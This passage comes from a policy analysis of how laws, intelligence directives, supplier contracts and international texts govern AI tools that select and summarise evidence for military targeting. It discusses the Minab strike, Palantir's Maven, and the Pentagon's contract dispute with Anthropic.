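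Just Security recommends judging targeting software partly on how well it identifies civilians and civilian buildings. None of the Senate bills it examined would systematically require an assessment of civilian harm before the Pentagon deployed an AI system. Kelly's bill would create a permanent civilian-harm office to oversee how work on civilian harm is incorporated into targeting. The office's duties are not specific to AI, but it could be the independent group that writes the second set of search questions.

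### Rules for intelligence analysts

Intelligence Community Directives 203 and 206 set the rules on uncertainty and sourcing. They have a similar limit to Directive 3000.09, because they may not cover an informal summary that a model produces for one target review.

In October 2024, the Biden administration issued a framework that barred national-security agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless they warned readers of this. It also barred them from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people.

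The warning would be useful, but the word "solely" makes it easy to avoid. If an analyst corrected one sentence in the misleading summary of Building 27, the summary would arguably no longer be based solely on AI, but it would still omit the same five records. The framework was also presidential policy, which a later president can change without Congress's approval.

Congress would normally impose new statutory duties on the intelligence agencies through a law separate from the defence act. The Senate's version, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, had reached the calendar for debate. A rule in the defence act alone might cover the command that uses a summary but not every agency that supplies the records.

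### Contracts as rules

A contract can determine what a tool does before any law on military AI takes effect. People familiar with Palantir's contracts said after the Minab strike that they make the government primarily responsible for the data. That division makes sense because a software company cannot send a drone to check whether a barracks has become a school.

It still does not settle who must warn the user that an entry is old. The government may be responsible for the date, while the supplier decides whether it appears on the screen. A contract could require the tool to show the date, the databases it did not search, and the checks it performs. With such a requirement, staff at Central Command might have been less likely to assume that Maven was checking for outdated information.

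Other contract terms could help with testing by requiring a supplier to notify the Pentagon before changing a model, let it test each version on sealed target files, and give it access to old versions after a bad strike. These terms would need no new law. But a contract gives rights to the parties who sign it, so a legal adviser could not enforce the terms herself, and much of the contract may be secret.

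Developers have used contracts mainly to exclude whole types of use. In February 2026 the Pentagon rejected contract safeguards that Anthropic wanted, which would have excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic objected, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and turned to OpenAI, according to Just Security.

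Neither exclusion would have stopped an analyst from using Claude to summarise the records on Building 27, because a person would still choose the target and the people in the records would be foreigners. The dispute was about important uses of AI, but even if Anthropic had won completely, that would have done almost nothing to solve the evidence problem.

The dispute ended Maven's use of Anthropic's models, and by September 2026 the Pentagon was preparing to move its remaining classified work off them as well. This showed that the Pentagon could replace a supplier whose terms it disliked, and that safeguards in one company's contract offered limited protection, since they would no longer apply once the company was replaced.

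Anthropic challenged the designation in court. The case can decide whether the government was entitled to treat the company as a risk, but not how accurate a summary must be or what a lawyer is entitled to see. It also would not settle how far other developers can insist on exclusions. A supplier with few competitors could probably insist on more exclusions than a supplier whose model the Pentagon can replace in a few months.

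Exclusions are hard to enforce. A company may see little of how its model is used on a classified network, and a ban on autonomous weapons is easier to check than a ban on misleading summaries. For selecting and summarizing evidence, a duty to test and disclose errors would be more useful than a list of forbidden uses.

### International texts

The newer international texts on military AI add mostly political commitments to the existing legal duties on verifying targets.

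The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024 and returned to the subject in 2025. The 2024 resolution, 79/239, affirms that international law applies to military AI systems throughout their life cycle and asks the Secretary-General to collect states' views. It does not bind states. It is broad enough to cover software that selects evidence, but it sets no performance requirements for such software.

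The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It is expressly not legally binding. It applies to military AI generally, including decision support. Under the declaration, states should train users to reduce the risk of automation bias and should make a system's data sources and documentation open to audit by the relevant defence personnel. A legal adviser could reasonably claim to be one of those personnel, but could not enforce that claim in court if her commander disagreed.

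The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and helps develop the law of war, sent recommendations on military AI to the UN Secretary-General in 2025. It wants people to keep control and judgement over decisions to use force, including when they rely on decision-support systems. This recommendation applies more directly to evidence selection than the organisation's older proposal for a treaty on autonomous weapons does, because that proposal concerns systems that apply force without human intervention. Many governments take the recommendations seriously, but they are not legally binding.

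Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. The ministry's staff must follow it, although it is not a statute. It has wider coverage than Directive 3000.09 because it applies to AI across defence, including weapons. A tool that summarises target files would fall under the policy and need a risk assessment and a responsible senior officer. That officer would still have to decide how much contrary evidence the tool may miss, because the policy does not set a figure.
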